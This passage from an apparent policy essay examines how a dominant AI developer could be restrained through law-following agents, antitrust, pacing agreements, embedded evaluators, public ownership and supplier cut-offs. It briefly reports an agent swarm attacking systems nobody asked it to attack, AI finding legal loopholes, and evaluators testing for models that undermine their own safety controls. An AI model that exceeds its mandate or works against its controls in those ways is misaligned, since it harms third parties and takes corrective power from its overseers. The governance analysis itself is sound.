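Another objection is that penalties may not deter AI agents. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make decisions people can't interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. A court could confiscate an agent's assets or order its deletion, but nobody knows whether the threat of this would change the agent's behaviour. This uncertainty is also the main reason to design agents that obey the law without being threatened. Fines can still deter the agents' owners, but not if the maximum fine equals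 only a few minutes of an owner's revenue.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct, instead of merely weighing the consequences of breaking it. An AI agent trained to behave like this might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. Without such training, it could follow every rule and still do great harm. The security researcher Bruce Schneier imagines giving an AI all the world's laws and financial information, then telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. He expects it to find loopholes, some too complicated for people to notice.

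A law-following agent would refuse to bribe a judge, but it might still tell DevCo to sell its most promising business unit cheaply to a company owned by the same shareholders. This is very close to Jan Leike's worry that a developer would outspend the drafters of a Windfall Clause in the search for loopholes.

### Courts and agencies with their own AI

Courts and regulators could also use AI against a developer like DevCo. *Superintelligence and Law* notes that some US federal judges already use AI for research and drafting, and that agencies could use AI agents to detect fraud and tax evasion. An agency with good AI could read millions of internal documents in a day. This would shorten some delays in cases like those against Microsoft and Google, but the defendant would still have a right to respond and appeal.

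While the leading developer is only weeks ahead, a regulator can buy a model almost as good as the developer's own. If DevCo had a decisive lead, the regulator would have to use a rival's weaker model or the older model that DevCo sells. An inferior model may be enough to check whether DevCo applied a payment formula correctly, but it would be less likely to uncover a complex scheme that a better model had designed to move profits out of reach.

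Using DevCo's own model would create a conflict of interest. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that developers could direct agents to enforce some laws and ignore others to suit their business. It also predicts that most legal AI will rely on a few underlying models, so a judge's assistant and an agency's investigator might make the same mistakes. A government could run the model on its own computers, as the Pentagon did with Claude, to stop the developer from changing it later, but this wouldn't remove a bias already trained into it. The court could ask a rival's model to review the same case, but disagreement wouldn't prove bias. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave nearly opposite advice about breach when neither had any reason to favour one side.

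If courts and agencies had AI powerful enough to restrain DevCo, they could also use it on everyone else. Governments now detect and punish only some violations. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that AI agents could make enforcement nearly perfect, with punishment for even the smallest offence. Civil disobedience would become much harder, and people who wanted to challenge a bad law might be punished before they could make their case. Agents could also write new rules faster than people could learn them.

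O'Keefe and colleagues think law-following agents would reduce the need for such surveillance, since a government has less reason to investigate agents it trusts to obey. That trust would be hard to justify for DevCo's private agents unless outsiders could inspect them. A legislature could limit the most powerful enforcement tools to the largest companies, where the danger is greatest and there is less personal privacy to protect. But a later government could extend them to everyone, since it would already have the technology.

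## Proposals to limit the lead or share control of it

Even if all of DevCo's agents obeyed the law, DevCo could lawfully keep its decisive lead. Several proposals would therefore take effect earlier, while rivals are still close behind and the leading developer still needs other people's money, chips and goodwill. The most prominent is for developers to agree to slow down together.

### Amodei's plan

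On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

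Amodei's plan has three steps. Each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models.

Enforcement starts with an obligation, and the second step would create one that doesn't exist today. Every developer near the front would have to accept it, since one that refused could overtake the rest. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man fully endorsed the plan. President Trump called the idea of AI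 taking over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chinese state media objected that the rules were being written before anyone had announced who would be included.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That version of pacing would make DevCo's conduct normal. Every developer would keep its best model for itself, and the public would know even less about who was ahead.

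A limit on research might not shrink the lead either. At the recent pace of Epoch AI's index, a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. If every developer slowed to half that pace, the leader would still be five points ahead, and the runner-up would need almost nine months to reach the leader's current score. If only the leader slowed to half pace, the runner-up would catch up with it in about nine months. Developers are much more likely to agree to a slowdown that applies to all of them, because it keeps everyone's place in the ranking.

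Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his own company was winning it. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself. Amodei seems to agree at least in part. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pace development more generally. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to excuse a developer from paying for harm it causes.

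*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier GovAI paper, set out four ways for developers to pause when a test reveals dangerous capabilities. The middle column of the table summarises the paper, and the last column covers who could act if a developer refused to pause.

| Version | How it works | Who could act against a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides, under public pressure | Nobody, except by criticising it |
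| Collective agreement | Developers agree in advance when to pause | The other developers, if the agreement is a binding contract |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests everyone's models, and all pause if any model fails | The other developers, with the auditor's evidence |
| Legal duty | The law requires the tests and the pause | The state |

The second and third versions give the developers' competitors the right to sue, and they have both the money and a reason to do so. But they might prefer to release each other from the agreement, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they rewrote theirs.

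### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei published his first essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to Musk's xAI. They claim the companies have already made an illegal agreement to slow down.

The subscribers' case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 1 doesn't require proof of a monopoly, so the subscribers avoid the main obstacle facing a customer whom a developer refuses to supply. They say Amodei publicly proposed the agreement and his rivals publicly accepted it within hours (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They also point to a working group that company representatives had allegedly attended since July.

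The subscribers say they are paying the same price for a product that will improve more slowly than it would have under competition. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and the slowdown makes it worth $2 a month less. Each subscriber loses $24 a year, and antitrust law triples damages, bringing the total to $72. For ten million subscribers, that would be $720 million a year. The subscribers concede in their complaint that the alleged slowdown has not yet affected any product on sale.

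The plaintiffs do not deny that AI is dangerous. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, says it could "kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous." A good precedent for them is *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

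The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case is the claim that there was an agreement. Someone can praise an essay without promising to follow it, and Altman's only specific commitment was to admit evaluators, which doesn't slow AI development. Companies that independently decide to be careful don't violate Section 1, even if they all do so at the same time. The working group's discussions could matter much more than anyone's online posts.

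SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take the claims against it to arbitration. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on November 16 that the judge had refused to separate it. The court had scheduled a first case conference for December 23 and does not appear to have ruled on whether the companies made an agreement or whether any such agreement was illegal.

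The lawsuit shows a serious difficulty with using contracts to pace AI development. A vague promise to slow down is hard to enforce, but a detailed one with deadlines and penalties would give the plaintiffs excellent evidence of an agreement.

### The case for a narrow waiver

Amodei anticipated this problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for an exemption, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

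Supporters of a waiver argue that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages even harmless cooperation, such as sharing safety test results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes this worry within the leading developers. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that US antitrust agencies announce in guidance that they will judge honest safety research under the "rule of reason". A court applying this rule weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, instead of condemning it automatically, as it would a price-fixing deal.

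The rule of reason would probably protect shared safety tests, but it would give less protection to an agreement to slow development. In its comments on the agencies' February 2026 inquiry into collaboration between competitors, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, said the main question should be whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. An agreement to slow development would restrict innovation deliberately. According to a second Lawfare article, a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

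Agency guidance also wouldn't stop private lawsuits like *Buist*, because it only describes what the agency itself intends to do. Congress could pass an exemption that binds everyone. The government could also sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, the law the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic. Such an agreement gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

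If a waiver is too broad, developers allowed to discuss when to release models could easily go on to discuss which customers to supply and what to charge. A safer waiver would cover only specific subjects, such as test results and the conditions for a pause, require an official to attend the meetings, and expire after a year or two. The expiry date matters because a limit that seems fair when four developers are close together might later protect whichever one has pulled ahead.

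### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators would fix the third link in enforcement, which is detecting and proving a breach. Outsiders may not know that DevCo's best model exists, but an evaluator working in its offices probably would. This part of the plan has progressed fastest because a developer can admit evaluators without its rivals' consent.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto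 their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have less access, and SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI has done less than it promised. In September Altman spoke of "employee-like access", but on November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would each study particular questions. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for models that try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).

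Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is a bad rule for catching misconduct, because the employee with the most to report may be the least willing to let the company know. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of groups but thought it fell short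 of Altman's pledge.

Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. This is valuable because it lets readers of a favourable report judge how much the evaluators could see.

An evaluator who discovers a serious problem can publish it, but can't stop the developer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. However, a bank supervisor works for an agency that can restrict the bank's business, and METR isn't part of any such agency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in a proposed framework that would require a government body to test every new frontier model before release. The body couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline.

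An evaluator's published report could still persuade investors and customers to leave, or support a lawsuit like the one California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI in November. Bonta claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

DevCo has little to fear from customers who can't go elsewhere, so the report would need to reach an official who can order it to stop. A law could go further and require DevCo to pause the work as soon as an evaluator reports certain findings, until a regulator or a judge lifts the pause. The work would then stop without waiting for a slow court, though a false alarm could delay a careful developer by months. The law would also give a few evaluators great power over companies that currently choose them.

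Even then, the current evaluators look for unsafe models and broken safety commitments. If they saw DevCo using a safe model to take over the software industry, they would have nothing to report.

### Several developers or one project

Amodei's plan assumes that several developers will keep competing. Some people would prefer that governments back, and perhaps run, a single project to build AGI for the United States and its allies. The developers would have to merge or sell, and legislatures would have to fund the project.

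Such a project would be easier to supervise. Inspectors would have one set of data centres to visit and one set of records to read. They wouldn't need to compare what rival companies told them, and no company could excuse a shortcut by pointing to a less careful competitor. The antitrust problem would largely disappear, because a single project could slow down without an agreement with domestic rivals.

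In a 2024 essay, Forethought tentatively argued against having only one Western AGI project, mostly because a single project would concentrate power. Forethought found the other effects hard to predict. A merger would end the race between Western developers, but China might respond by racing harder. One project might afford better security than several companies, but it would also be a more tempting target for spies.

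The essay's concern about power matters for enforcement because much of the restraint on AI developers comes from their rivals. Microsoft had the contract and the money to challenge OpenAI. Amazon reportedly alerted the government to the weakness in Anthropic's model. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it could turn to OpenAI. A researcher who objects to one developer's conduct can resign and work for another. If there were only one project, that researcher would have no other developer to work for, and a judge couldn't get a second opinion on a technical claim from an equally good model.

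A government that runs the project would also have to enforce the law against itself. It could withhold the best model from the public and cite national security. Courts review such claims, but often slowly and deferentially, and a government with the only advanced AI might need the cooperation of fewer people.

Several developers can also fail to restrain each other. If one gains a decisive lead, the rest stop being a check on it, leaving a single project that nobody chose. Amodei thinks the cost of computing power naturally concentrates economic power in AI, but that this is very different from only one or a few companies surviving (Fortune (2026)). The better choice therefore depends on how likely the lead is to grow. As long as leads last weeks, merging the developers would give up a working check to prevent a danger that may not arrive. If one developer were clearly pulling ahead of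 the others, public supervision of it would look much better, but by then it would also be harder to impose.

A government could also let companies compete on products while one body controls the most dangerous research. That body would need the same access as an embedded evaluator, plus the power to block research.

### Public ownership

The state can also buy all or part of a developer. An owner can give orders without first detecting a breach and proving it to a judge, so a state with full ownership could mostly rely on its power to dismiss the managers instead of on legal enforcement. That power has limits. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he was reinstated within days.

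The US president can't simply take over a company. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown* (1952) that he had no authority to do so. Congress could authorise a purchase, but the Constitution requires fair compensation, which normally means market value. A developer with a decisive lead could be worth more than the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends each year. Buying a developer while several were still closely matched would cost much less, but it would be hard to know which one to buy.

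A partial stake costs less but may bring no control. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A stake like that mainly gives the public money. The federal government already collects 21% of a company's taxable profits through corporate tax. If a developer with $100 billion in taxable profits paid $21 billion in tax and gave the rest to its shareholders, a 10% stake would bring in another $7.9 billion. If the developer reinvested all its after-tax profits, as DevCo might, the public would receive no dividend and would have to sell shares to make money from its stake.

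A "golden share" gives the state control over particular decisions without a large part of the profits. The US government obtained one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. The share lets the president block steps such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. A similar share in an AI developer could require the company to get the government's consent before buying a rival, moving its best model abroad or ending sales to the public. The government would have the most leverage to get such a share while the developer still needed permission for something. California's and Delaware's attorneys general used this kind of leverage to win their conditions from OpenAI.

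Ownership also gives the state a reason not to enforce the law against DevCo. The government's shares would rise in value whenever DevCo took business from another company, and the treasury would bear part of the loss if a judgment cost DevCo a trillion dollars. A golden share avoids most of this conflict because it pays little or nothing. An independent public fund might also help if ministers could not tell it how to vote. Neither works if the government wants the developer's power for itself.

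### Suppliers that could stop service

Suppliers could strengthen the remedy because they can act without seizing anything. A developer's contract with a cloud company might require the cloud company to reduce its service if a court or an arbitrator finds that the developer has broken a promise to the public, and to keep it reduced until the developer fulfills that promise. This would affect the developer within hours, and nobody would have to collect a fine. Without such a clause, the cloud company would itself breach the contract by reducing service.

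How quickly a threat works depends on what the supplier provides:

- A cloud company can switch off computers that it owns and the developer rents.
- A chipmaker usually can't disable chips it has already sold, so it can only refuse to sell more.
- An electricity company could stop everything at once, but utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers who pay their bills.

Refusing to sell a developer more chips can still shrink its lead over time. Suppose DevCo has three times as many chips as its closest rival, and both have been tripling their supply every year. If DevCo's supply stops growing and the rival's keeps tripling, the rival will have as many chips after one year. DevCo might still stay ahead because its software is better. It could also buy chips through another company unless the seller checked who was using them.

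A cloud company that cut off a developer on its own would probably just lose a customer, since large developers rent from several. But if all the cloud companies agreed to cut off the same developer, it could sue them for a group boycott under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The cloud companies would need a waiver, as would developers who want to slow down together, or a law that requires them to act.

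Suppliers also lose leverage as developers build their own infrastructure. Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres. Musk's xAI used gas turbines to help power its data centre in Memphis. Such companies still depend on others, since Google doesn't manufacture its chips and the factories that make them need ASML's machines. But a supplier further back can only slow the developer's growth, because it can't turn off equipment the developer already has.

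Many suppliers also profit from the developer's success. If a broken promise made OpenAI 10% more valuable, Microsoft's $135 billion stake would gain about $13.5 billion. Microsoft would lose that gain, and put its cloud orders from OpenAI at risk, if it switched off OpenAI's computers. Another supplier, Amazon, also planned to invest in OpenAI. Neither company has much reason to enforce a promise OpenAI made to others.

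Suppliers may instead use their leverage for their own benefit. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* describes a claim by ChatGPT users that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A judge dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration.

A legislature could reduce the conflict of interest by barring large cloud companies from owning shares in the developers they supply, or by letting a regulator decide when to stop service. It would have to act while the developer still bought computing power from others, as most leading developers now do at least in part, and before the developer had enough chips and electricity of its own to do without them.
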